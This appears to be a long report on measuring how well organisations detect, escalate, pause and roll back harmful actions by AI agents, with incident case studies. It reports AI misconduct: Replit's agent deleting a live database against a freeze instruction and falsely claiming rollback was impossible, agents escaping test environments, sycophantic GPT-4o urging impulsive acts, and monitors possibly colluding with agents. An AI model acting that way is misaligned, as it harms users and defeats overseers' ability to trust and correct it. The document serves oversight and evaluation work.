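Planted records can measure how quickly reviewers respond, but a drill can also test whether a reviewer can reach a manager at 3 a.m., which planted records don't always do. For example, an agent could email a fake customer list to an address that the organisation secretly owns. Somebody outside the response team notes when the agent sends the email, when the monitor flags it, when a person opens the alert and when someone with authority decides what to do. The observer reveals the drill before anyone shuts down a real system.

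Drills should come without warning and at random times, including nights and weekends. A team that expects a drill on Tuesday morning will have its best people at their desks. In the running example, drills held only during the day would all give a latency of about an hour and miss the overnight delay that affects two-thirds of flags.

American nuclear plants score emergency drills by the share of key tasks that staff complete accurately and on time, which is a better model than average latency. Escalation drills should also measure accuracy, because a manager can decide quickly by stopping every reported agent. Some drills should involve a harmless action that looks alarming, where the right decision is to let the agent continue.

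A few drills establish little about the slowest cases. By the rule of three, if all of 20 drills finish within the limit, the true share of late decisions could still be as high as 15%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 60 consecutive successful drills. At one a week, that is over a year, and the staff and the agents will change in that time. Most organisations will have to accept a rougher estimate, but even five drills could reveal that nobody answers the phone at night.

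### Automatic pauses

An agent can email a file or delete a database in seconds, faster than any manager can make a decision. For harms like these, the objection that escalation latency doesn't matter is correct about people, as the 0% in the running example shows.

Software can hold a suspicious action until a person decides whether to allow it, so a slow decision delays the agent's work rather than giving damage time to happen. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a program for its risky evaluations that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also tested its newer tools on the cases in its October account, and they blocked all of them. Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the result is weaker evidence of how the tools would handle new ones.

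A check has to come before an action to prevent it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's work while the agent keeps working. The system can stop some conversations but can only send an alert about others. According to the guide, an action may be complete before the system identifies a concern, and stopping a conversation does not undo earlier actions. Such a system could interrupt an agent copying a database in 40 steps, but it might be too late to stop a single email.

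Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time checks on model outputs once added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on every output and the expensive one only on the small share that looked risky.

False stops may do more harm. The monitor in the running example raises about 182 false alarms a day. If each one paused an agent for 15 minutes before a reviewer released it, and reviewers were available at all hours, the organisation would lose about 46 hours of agents' work a day. If reviewers worked only during the day, agents paused overnight would wait an average of eight hours for the shift to start, and the loss would exceed 1,000 hours a day. Human latency still matters when pauses are automatic because it determines how much work each false stop wastes.

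A false stop can also mean losing a whole task. OpenAI's guide says there is no general way to resume a conversation that its monitoring has stopped. It also says the system can flag legitimate activity but doesn't give a rate, so developers cannot estimate in advance how often they will lose work this way. Companies that sell automatic stopping should publish the share of harmless sessions it interrupts and the share of harmful actions it stops in time.

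An organisation can reduce the time lost to false stops by pausing agents only before actions that would be hard to reverse. If a tenth of the false alarms in the running example concerned such actions, and reviewers worked at all hours, false stops would waste less than five hours a day.

The organisation can also slow the harm. If it held every email containing customer data for two hours, and had reviewers working at night, a one-hour latency would be short enough to stop a leak that the monitor had flagged. However, every legitimate email of that kind would also arrive two hours late. Anthropic said in its October account that it had taken a blunter measure, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

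## Stopping an AI system and rolling back its actions

Once someone with authority decides to act, the organisation still has to carry out the decision. This involves four operations that can succeed or fail separately, though people often call all of them "rollback".

| Operation | What it achieves | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent takes no further actions | Time from the order to the last action by the agent or anything it started |
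| Withdraw | The agent's passwords, keys and permissions no longer work | Time until the last of them fails |
| Restore | Data, software or a model version returns to an earlier state | Time taken, and how much good work is lost |
| Repair | People and systems outside the organisation recover from the effects | Share of those affected who get a remedy, and how soon |

Suppose a shop's billing agent starts charging customers ten times the right amount, and staff stop it within a minute. If the agent has copied its password into a script that runs every night, the wrong charges will continue until someone revokes the password. Restoring the database corrects the shop's records, but customers who have already paid still need refunds. If the shop reported "rollback in one minute", that figure would cover only stopping the agent.

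Stopping an AI system can mean stopping more than one program. Reid and colleagues describe a supervising agent that has launched sub-agents, which may keep running unseen after staff terminate the supervisor. They recommend passing the shutdown order down to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit, so that any sub-agent the order doesn't reach will still shut down when its time runs out.

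Rolling back an agent also means restoring both its context and what it has changed in the world, a distinction drawn in *Revisable by Design* (2026). The context is the information the agent has accumulated. If staff return only the context to a point before a payment, the agent may pay again, a fault that Wang and colleagues note in current tools. If staff restore only the data, the agent may continue as though its deleted work still existed. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a tool that restores both together and keeps a record of the failed attempt for the agent to use.

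Even a perfect restoration may not fix the underlying error. Wang and colleagues estimated that returning the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. An AI model made these judgements and nobody reran the agents to check them, but they give good reason to find the cause of a failure before restarting an agent.

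### Recovery objectives

Organisations that run computer systems usually set two targets for restoring them. The recovery time objective is the longest that restoration may take. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent work the organisation is willing to lose, measured in time. A company that backs up its database every hour might set a recovery point objective of one hour.

That target works for a broken disk, which people notice at once. An agent that quietly corrupts records is different, because every backup made after the corruption contains it. The organisation has to go back to the last clean copy:

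work lost = time between the last clean backup and the harmful action + escalation latency

In the running example, if the decision comes one hour after the harmful action, the organisation could lose up to two hours of work, even with hourly backups. In the midnight case, where the latency is just under ten hours, it could lose nearly 11 hours of work. If all the agents' work went into that database, the organisation would discard up to 46,000 actions to remove one harmful one. If it keeps backups for only seven days and discovers the harm on the eighth day, it has no clean copy to restore.

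Undoing only the harmful actions would save the rest of the work. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that attempt this. STRATUS keeps a list of its actions so that it can reverse them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance, such as a refund for a payment, and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. Both approaches become harder once other work depends on the mistake. For example, if an agent sets a wrong price and 300 customers order at it, correcting the price doesn't correct their orders.

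### DORA's measures of failed changes

Software teams already measure how often their changes fail and how quickly they recover. The best-known measures come from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. DORA's change fail rate is the share of software releases that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. Its failed deployment recovery time is how long a team takes to recover from such a release.

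DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. They reported a wide range of recovery times:

| Usual time to restore service | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 21.3% |
| An hour to a day | 35.3% |
| A day to a week | 28.0% |
| A week to a month | 9.4% |
| One to six months | 4.9% |
| More than six months | 1.0% |

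The typical respondent put the change fail rate between 8% and 16%, and about 38% put it higher. These are estimates, not measurements from respondents' systems.

DORA found that people who used AI more reported faster software delivery but also more instability, a measure that combines the change fail rate with the share of releases that teams make to fix bugs. Instability was associated with worse products and with burnout just as strongly among heavy users of AI as among others, so DORA found no sign that AI makes instability matter less by speeding up the fixes.

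The survey cannot show that AI caused the instability. It also provides little evidence about autonomous agents, because 61% of respondents never used AI that way at the time. More recent data from DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, suggests that change failure rates have become more volatile, with rates at many organisations moving three percentage points either side of a 4% benchmark. DX attributes some of this to AI amplifying existing problems. Its benchmark is far below the rate DORA's typical respondent reported, so a team's own past rate is a better comparison than either figure.

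Harm can also grow even if the fail rate doesn't rise. If a team releases 100 changes a week, 10% fail, and each failure takes two hours to fix, the result is 20 hours of poor service a week. If agents double the number of changes while the fail rate and recovery time stay the same, that becomes 40 hours.

DORA's recovery time ends when the service works again, so the shop with the faulty billing agent could record a recovery time of one hour while thousands of customers were still waiting for refunds.

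### The irreversible share

Suppose an agent makes 20 changes a minute for 45 minutes before somebody stops it. It will have made 900 changes. If 5% of them are irreversible, 45 changes will remain however good the rollback is.

| Rollback speed | Time to reverse the other 855 | Changes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a minute | 86 minutes | 45 |
| 100 a minute | 9 minutes | 45 |
| Instant | None | 45 |

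Stopping the agent in half the time, or halving the share of its actions that are irreversible, would halve the number of actions that remain after rollback. Rollback speed still matters, because a wrong price does more damage the longer it stays in place. But an organisation that reports only its rollback speed leaves out the harm it cannot undo, so it should also report the irreversible share.

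Even a quick stop may come too late to reverse all of an AI system's actions. If the system makes 20 changes a minute, and each independently has a 5% chance of being irreversible, the chance that staff can undo everything is 36% after one minute and under 1% after five.

The organisation could require approval for irreversible actions, but this agent would attempt one a minute on average. At 12 minutes per review, the agent would spend most of its time waiting. Approval is more practical if the organisation first makes more actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a recoverable folder.

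The share of an AI system's actions that can be reversed is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as reversible. *Revisable by Design* proposes a "reversibility ratio" for each task, which it treats as fixed by the agent's tools and known before the task begins. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that tools alone determine whether actions can be reversed. In its experiments with files, databases and web browsers, recovery depended on what earlier state the system had saved, what had changed since, and which recovery method people used.

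Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. They could compare 481 of these ratings with labels supplied with the tools, and the labels implied a different rating for 118. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved 148 ratings, only 75 of which matched the draft ratings. An organisation that reports that 5% of actions are irreversible should therefore explain its rule, such as counting every action that it could not undo within a day.

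It should also weight the share by possible harm. The 45 remaining changes could be harmless log entries or 45 payments to a fraudster.

### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

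| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday, April 28 | Began returning to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Completed the return, which took about 24 hours |

The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. OpenAI said it took a day to restore the old version in order to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems. The change to the instructions reduced the harm while the slower restoration went ahead.

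OpenAI restored the earlier model, but this could not undo the update's effects on users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some may have quit a job or ended a relationship on its advice. OpenAI's account lists many improvements to testing but does not mention any attempt to find people the update had harmed.

### Replit's agent deletes a database

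In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and had told it to change nothing without permission.

Replit's agent then told the user that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried anyway, and it worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he announced that the rollback had worked on July 19, the day after he discovered the deletion. According to The Stack, Replit's own documentation had stated that rollback covered database changes. Rollback was available, but a user who believed the agent would have lost the data, so an agent that has just caused damage is a poor source on whether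 it can be undone.

Lemkin also found that he could not enforce a freeze on changes. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a planning-only mode, and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. The separation is the most valuable of these because it does not rely on the agent following instructions.

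An incident count would not have captured the recovery. The AI-written explanation in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss".

### Knight Capital makes its losses worse

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose trading software failed on August 1, 2012. The software was not AI, but it acted faster than people could follow, and the regulator's investigation is unusually detailed. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened:

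1. Knight installed new code on its order-sending servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old function.
3. The old function no longer recognised when an order was complete, because Knight had moved the relevant code in 2005 without retesting it. The server kept sending orders.
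4. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. The old function then started running on those servers too.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Removing the latest change, usually a sensible response to a fault, failed at Knight because orders kept arriving with the new setting, so the old software was no longer safe to run. Disconnecting from the market first would have limited the damage while staff investigated. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

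Stopping the system did not reverse its trades either. Knight still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had to buy back another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. Closing these positions cost Knight $460 million.

### What nobody can take back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them can run the model independently. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people use it. A commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute observed that OpenAI could not have rolled back GPT-4o if it had been an open model. Because the developer cannot stop, withdraw or restore copies held by others, all the useful checks have to come before publication.

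An organisation can partly undo the effects of a sent message by sending a correction. It can measure how many recipients open the correction and how soon, but not how many had already acted on the original.

Whether a data leak can be reversed depends on what leaked. If an agent publishes a password, staff can make the leaked copy useless by changing the password, provided nobody has used it yet. A leaked medical record stays true, so closing the leak only prevents further copying. An organisation should therefore classify leaks by what they contain, instead of giving them all one reversibility rating.

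A service that people depend on may have a working stop button that nobody is willing to press. Suppose a hospital's agents book 5,000 appointments a day and its staff could book 800 by hand, a fallback capacity of 16%. A manager who suspects a fault will be under great pressure to leave the agents running, and a law that requires a stop function does not remove that pressure.

The hospital could measure its fallback capacity by switching off the agents for one clinic on a quiet morning and counting how many appointments staff book. It could then increase that capacity by training more staff or keeping an older, simpler booking system ready. OpenAI had a good fallback in April 2025 because it could replace the faulty model with the previous one instead of shutting down ChatGPT.

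### Rehearsing restoration

An organisation with a backup has copied some data, but the copy may be incomplete, staff may be unable to find the password, or the restored system may not work with everything that has changed since. Replit's documentation and its agent contradicted each other about rollback, and Lemkin learned which was right only by trying it. Knight could have discovered that its old code was dangerous by rehearsing on a test system.

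For this reason, an organisation should claim only the restoration that it has rehearsed. A useful rehearsal might go as follows:

1. Make a separate copy of the live system, with no connection to real customers.
2. Have an agent make several hundred known changes, including some through sub-agents.
3. Let ordinary work continue on the copy for as long as a typical escalation takes.
4. Stop the agent, withdraw its access and restore the data, without asking the agent for help.
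5. Compare the result with a record of what the data should contain.
6. Restart the agent and check that it does not repeat the fault or any payments.

Staff should record how long each operation took, how much good work they lost, and which changes they failed to reverse. Suppose the organisation's list of tools implies that 45 of 900 changes (5%) are irreversible, but staff fail to reverse 120 (13%) in the rehearsal because later work depended on them. The organisation should report the measured 13%.

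Rehearsals carry some risk. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using made-up data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Every rehearsal should end with a check that nothing from it has reached the live system.

As with escalation drills, a few successes are weak evidence. If 12 monthly rehearsals all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. The organisation should rehearse again after any major change and publish the date of the last rehearsal with the result.

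## Combining, reporting and checking the measures

An organisation that has run seeded tests, escalation drills and restoration rehearsals has a result for each step of containment. Customers will also want to know how well the whole process works, and they have good reason to ask who checked the figures.

### The containment probability

An organisation contains a harmful action only if the action passes all five steps, so the containment probability is a product:

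containment probability = P(seen) × P(flagged, if seen) × P(confirmed, if flagged) × P(in time, if confirmed) × P(undone, if in time)

Each probability covers only the harmful actions for which every earlier step succeeded. For instance, P(confirmed, if flagged) is the share of flagged harmful actions that reviewers recognise as harmful, so it excludes those the monitor missed. Blocking an irreversible action before the agent takes it counts as undoing it.

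The running example has 10 harmful actions a day, 95% coverage and an 80% detection rate. The table adds invented figures for the other three steps.

| Step | Chance of passing | Harmful actions remaining in the process | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 95% | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| Flagged | 80% | 7.60 | 1.90 |
| Confirmed | 90% | 6.84 | 0.76 |
| Acted on in time | 70% | 4.79 | 2.05 |
| Undone | 90% | 4.31 | 0.48 |

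Every step succeeds at least 70% of the time, yet the organisation contains only 43% of harmful actions. Nearly six a day get past it. If the organisation made every decision in time, containment would rise to 62%. Perfect rollback would raise it only to 48%, because most failures happen before anyone attempts a rollback.

Results from separate tests do not always fit the formula. Suppose the organisation tests its reviewers by placing fake alerts directly in their queue, and these are subtler than the cases its monitor usually flags. The reviewers might catch 75% of them, which would put containment at 36%. Latency can cause a similar error if the organisation measures it as the share of all planted cases that got a decision in time. This would count monitor and reviewer misses twice and give a containment figure of 31%.

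Following one set of planted cases through the whole process avoids both errors. If the monitor flags 160 of 200 cases, the reviewers' score should be based on those 160, and the latency score should be based on the cases the reviewers confirmed. Coverage and rollback still need separate tests, because a planted record is already in the monitored stream and there is no real damage to reverse.

### The effect of losing two reviewers

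The five chances also affect one another. For example, suppose 30% of confirmed harmful actions do their damage before anybody could decide, 50% take a day, and 20% take a week. With eight reviewers on the day shift, the longest latency in the running example is 17 hours, so 70% of decisions come in time.

With six reviewers, 300 alerts are waiting after 30 days, and a new one takes more than a day to reach the front of the queue. Reviewers then decide in time only for harms that take a week to occur, and containment falls from 43% to 12%. After about four months the wait exceeds a week, and containment approaches zero.

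The monitor is as good as before and the reviewers are as accurate, so an organisation that tested only those two would find nothing wrong. Even 12% is probably optimistic, because it assumes that staff can still undo 90% of the harm, although a longer delay allows more work to be built on the mistake.

The six reviewers could prevent the backlog by spending 38 seconds less on each alert. Based on the invented catch rates in the section on reviewer bandwidth, they would then catch about 88% of the real cases instead of 90%, and containment would be 42%. This is much better than letting the queue grow, but the time saving needed is small because the team is barely overloaded. If the number of alerts doubled, the reviewers would have to rush so much that they would catch fewer than 60% of the real cases, and containment would drop below 29%.

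### When the monitor shares the agent's weaknesses

The formula is correct even if the steps depend on one another, as long as each chance describes real harmful actions. But organisations mostly estimate the chances from planted cases, which may not reveal a weakness that the agent and its monitor share.

A monitor may share weaknesses with the agent it oversees because the two are often closely related. AISI says it is typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) adds that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If an agent deletes a folder after mistaking the files for duplicates, a monitor built from the same model may make the same mistake and fail to flag the deletion.

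Suppose 40% of real harmful actions come from errors of this kind, and the monitor flags 30% of those and 80% of the rest. Its true detection rate is 60%, and containment is 32%. A seeded test made up of obvious sabotage would still show a detection rate of 80%.

Adding a second monitor may not help. Two monitors that each miss 20% of cases would together miss only 4% if their errors were unrelated, which would raise containment to 52%. But if both came from the same model, they might miss nearly the same 20%. The organisation can test this by giving both monitors the same 100 planted cases and counting how many both miss. About four would suggest unrelated errors, while 18 would mean the second monitor adds very little. Some of the cases should reproduce mistakes the organisation's agents have made, since people inventing cases may not think of them.

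Training could create a more serious connection between agent and monitor. Developers use AI models to score the work of models in training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that heavy use of such scorers raises the risk that they will cooperate with the trained model to conceal misalignment. An organisation that feared similar cooperation between its agent and monitor could not treat the monitor's misses as accidents, and would want at least one check that does not use a related model.

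Ordinary equipment can also be a shared cause of failure. If one login system controls the logs, the alerts and the backups, its failure disables several steps at once. Testing each step separately while the login system works would give good results, but a drill that begins by switching off the login system on a test copy would reveal the problem.

### Uncertain inputs and rare disasters

Each probability in the formula is an estimate, and the errors combine. If the organisation based each of the five estimates on 50 cases, the 95% range for containment would be about 33% to 56%. Multiplying the low ends of the five ranges would give 20%, which is too pessimistic because the five estimates will rarely all be too high by chance.

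That range covers only chance, not error from unrealistic planted cases or from changes in the agents since the test. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. An organisation should therefore give the date of each test and the model it covered. A containment figure that combines a detection rate from March with a rehearsal from November may not match the system as it was at any one time.

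Averages can also mislead when some harmful actions do far more damage than others. Suppose the organisation's agents take 1,000 harmful actions in 100 days. The organisation contains 430 of the 990 minor ones but none of the other ten, which are leaks of customer records, each a thousand times as damaging as a minor action. Overall containment is still 43%, but the organisation has prevented only 4% of the damage.

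Calculating containment separately for each serious kind of harm is simpler than weighting by damage, which would help but requires weights that nobody knows. In this example, the organisation would report 43% for minor harm and 0% for leaks, which would give it a strong reason to hold outgoing customer data for approval.

### One score or several minimum levels

Hollnagel objects that a single score hides where the problems are. His objection also applies to the containment probability, even though multiplying the steps is justified. The two organisations below have the same score.

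| Step | Organisation C | Organisation D |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 95% | 99% |
| Flagged | 80% | 99% |
| Confirmed | 90% | 99% |
| Acted on in time | 70% | 99% |
| Undone | 90% | 45% |
| Containment probability | 43% | 43% |

C probably needs night reviewers, while D needs better backups, but the score doesn't show either need. It also doesn't show that a hospital choosing between them might reject D outright because it can't risk losing patient records.

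An organisation could instead publish all five results and set a minimum for each. Minimums prevent a strong monitor from compensating for backups that do not work. But they can be too lenient in combination, since five steps that each just meet a minimum of 80% give a containment probability of 33%. To contain 80% of harmful actions, an organisation would need about 96% at every step. Setting a minimum for the product of the five results as well therefore makes sense.

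The organisation should publish the percentages alongside any pass marks, because a threshold reveals little when nearly everyone meets it, as the colour ratings for American nuclear plants show. It should also publish some measures of demand. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric is adequate, but that several can make up for one another's weaknesses. In their example, a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work are also rising, and the two trends together could be a serious warning.

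### What happens when the measures become targets

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. If managers' bonuses depend on oversight figures, some managers will find it easier to improve the figures than to improve the oversight itself.

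| Measure | A way to inflate it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Leave risky work, such as evaluations, out of the total | Compare the total with the computing bill, and report each type of deployment separately |
| Detection rate | Plant easy cases | Have outsiders write some of the cases |
| Reviewer bandwidth | Test only the best reviewers | Test everyone at random during ordinary shifts |
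| Escalation latency | Start the clock at the alert, or dismiss difficult cases quickly | Start it at the harmful action, and count wrong decisions as failures |
| Rollback speed | Rehearse only simple restorations | Have someone else choose the changes, and report what staff could not undo |

This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers who see the planted cases will naturally adjust the monitor until it catches them. The measured detection rate might rise from 80% to 95% while the monitor becomes no better at catching anything else. To check for this, the organisation can keep a fifth of the cases secret from the engineers. A score of 95% on the familiar cases and 80% on the secret ones would show that most of the improvement was specific to the test.

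Another protection is to report measures that trade off against each other. A company can raise its detection rate by flagging more actions, but its review load will rise too. It can cut the load by hurrying reviewers, but they will miss more planted cases.

Incident counts are also targets, and they are easier to improve dishonestly than capacity measures. An organisation that stops looking for harm will record fewer incidents, but if it stops looking at planted cases, its score falls because it knows how many it planted. This is one of the strongest practical arguments for capacity measures, although planted cases protect only against neglect, not against someone who plants easy ones.

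### Capacity that nobody uses

One objection to capacity measures is that a company could score well on every test and still leave its safeguards unused. OpenAI's monitor, for example, was reportedly off during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

This objection is correct about any measure that describes what a company could do. The best answer is to keep records of what it did:

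- **Monitoring:** when the monitor was off, for which agents, and who approved that.
- **Alerts:** how many alerts people opened, and how many confirmed cases led to a recorded action.
- **Interventions:** how often staff stopped an agent, refused it a permission or rejected its work.
- **Missed defects:** how many faults in finished work came to light only after a reviewer had approved it.

Some of these records are direct inputs to the formula. If the organisation in the running example switched its monitor off for a fifth of its agents' work, coverage would fall from 95% to 76% and containment from 43% to 34%.

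Some measures need careful interpretation. A year in which nobody stopped an agent could mean that the agents behaved well or that managers were unwilling to interrupt them. An unannounced drill would help distinguish the two. The organisation could also compare results from announced and unannounced tests. If reviewers caught 90% of planted cases when they expected a test and 65% when they did not, the difference would be a rough measure of the capacity they leave unused in ordinary work.

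Looking back for missed defects probably gives the most informative of the four records, and it takes the most work. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies review in retrospect how effective their oversight was, but rank this as the hardest of their oversight metrics to implement. They suggest starting with simpler records, such as lists of AI systems' permissions.

### What the law requires

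The EU's AI Act has rules about both oversight capacity and incidents. These rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. They probably wouldn't cover the coding agents in the running example.

| Provision | Main requirement | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them | Capacity |
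| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must report serious incidents | Both |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days | Incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Incidents |

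Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73, which is in a different part of the Act, kept its original date but will probably have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

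The capacity rules require certain abilities but set no level of performance. Article 14, for example, requires a way to interrupt a system but does not specify how quickly an interruption must work or what share of harmful actions overseers should catch. A company could comply with Article 26 by appointing trained people with suitable authority, without ever finding out whether they notice problems.

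The incident rules share the weakness of every incident count, because their deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. Both laws set shorter deadlines for urgent cases. SB 53 gives a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a company could take 72 days to discover what its agent did, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, without missing such a deadline.

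SB 53 mostly defines critical incidents by severe harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These cases need not hurt anyone, so the law covers at least some near misses. Reports go to the state and are exempt from public records requests, so customers do not see them.

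Other rules come closer to requiring outside checks on oversight. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 separately requires a developer to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They also cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for model evaluations. None of these provisions requires a company to publish a containment probability or the results it is based on.

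### Who can check the figures

Customers cannot plant test cases in an AI company's internal systems, and a company that tests its own oversight has a stake in the result. One solution is to let independent evaluators work inside the company. These embedded evaluators can have access to systems, staff and documents that an outsider testing a model over the internet cannot.

METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the company's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

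Evaluators also need to decide what to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting from a developer's safety claims and trying to verify or falsify them. monika_j and Hobbhahn apply this approach to monitoring, using six claims, including that monitors cover every internal setting where AI systems work, that they would detect an AI system running inside the company but outside its control, and that the company can trust the monitors themselves.

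The coverage and detection claims correspond to the first two steps of containment. The trust claim addresses the risk that a monitor shares the agent's weaknesses or helps conceal its behaviour. The claim that "monitors cover every internal setting" is also useful because a single unmonitored setting would disprove it, whereas a claim of "strong oversight" is hard to disprove.

monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out ways of limiting damage, such as blocking an action. Their proposal therefore tests whether a company would notice and properly disclose a problem, but not whether it could undo one. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test coverage, accuracy and escalation together, which would come closer to measuring containment. Even then, someone would have to add a restoration rehearsal.

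Developers began giving evaluators wider access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR on October 15. Anthropic said it could not publish all the information relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see that information and report their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms differ between arrangements.

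| Evaluator and company | Access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs formal confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees tell it |
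| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, evaluations and records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) highlighted the company's power over sensitive findings. Both points proved important within three weeks, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

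METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement, which is better than not knowing that evidence is missing, but they still cannot check the reasoning. That assessment concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, a subject that involves many trade secrets. A competitor would learn much less from a catch rate or a typical escalation time, so companies should find it easier to agree in advance not to redact such figures.

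The limits at OpenAI could affect oversight measures more directly. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is particularly restrictive because a company may use its newest models internally for months before releasing them. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see them.

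Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which OpenAI cannot seek a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something employees said, Apollo can say so publicly. Readers would then know that Apollo had heard something it could not report, but not what it was.

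Critics compared these terms with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

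Von Arx's point about employees matters here because a reviewer might mention over lunch that reviewers routinely skip long cases, which a monitor's records would not show. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is still welcome, which seems right. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitors, which could do more to check the monitors' detection rate than general access would.

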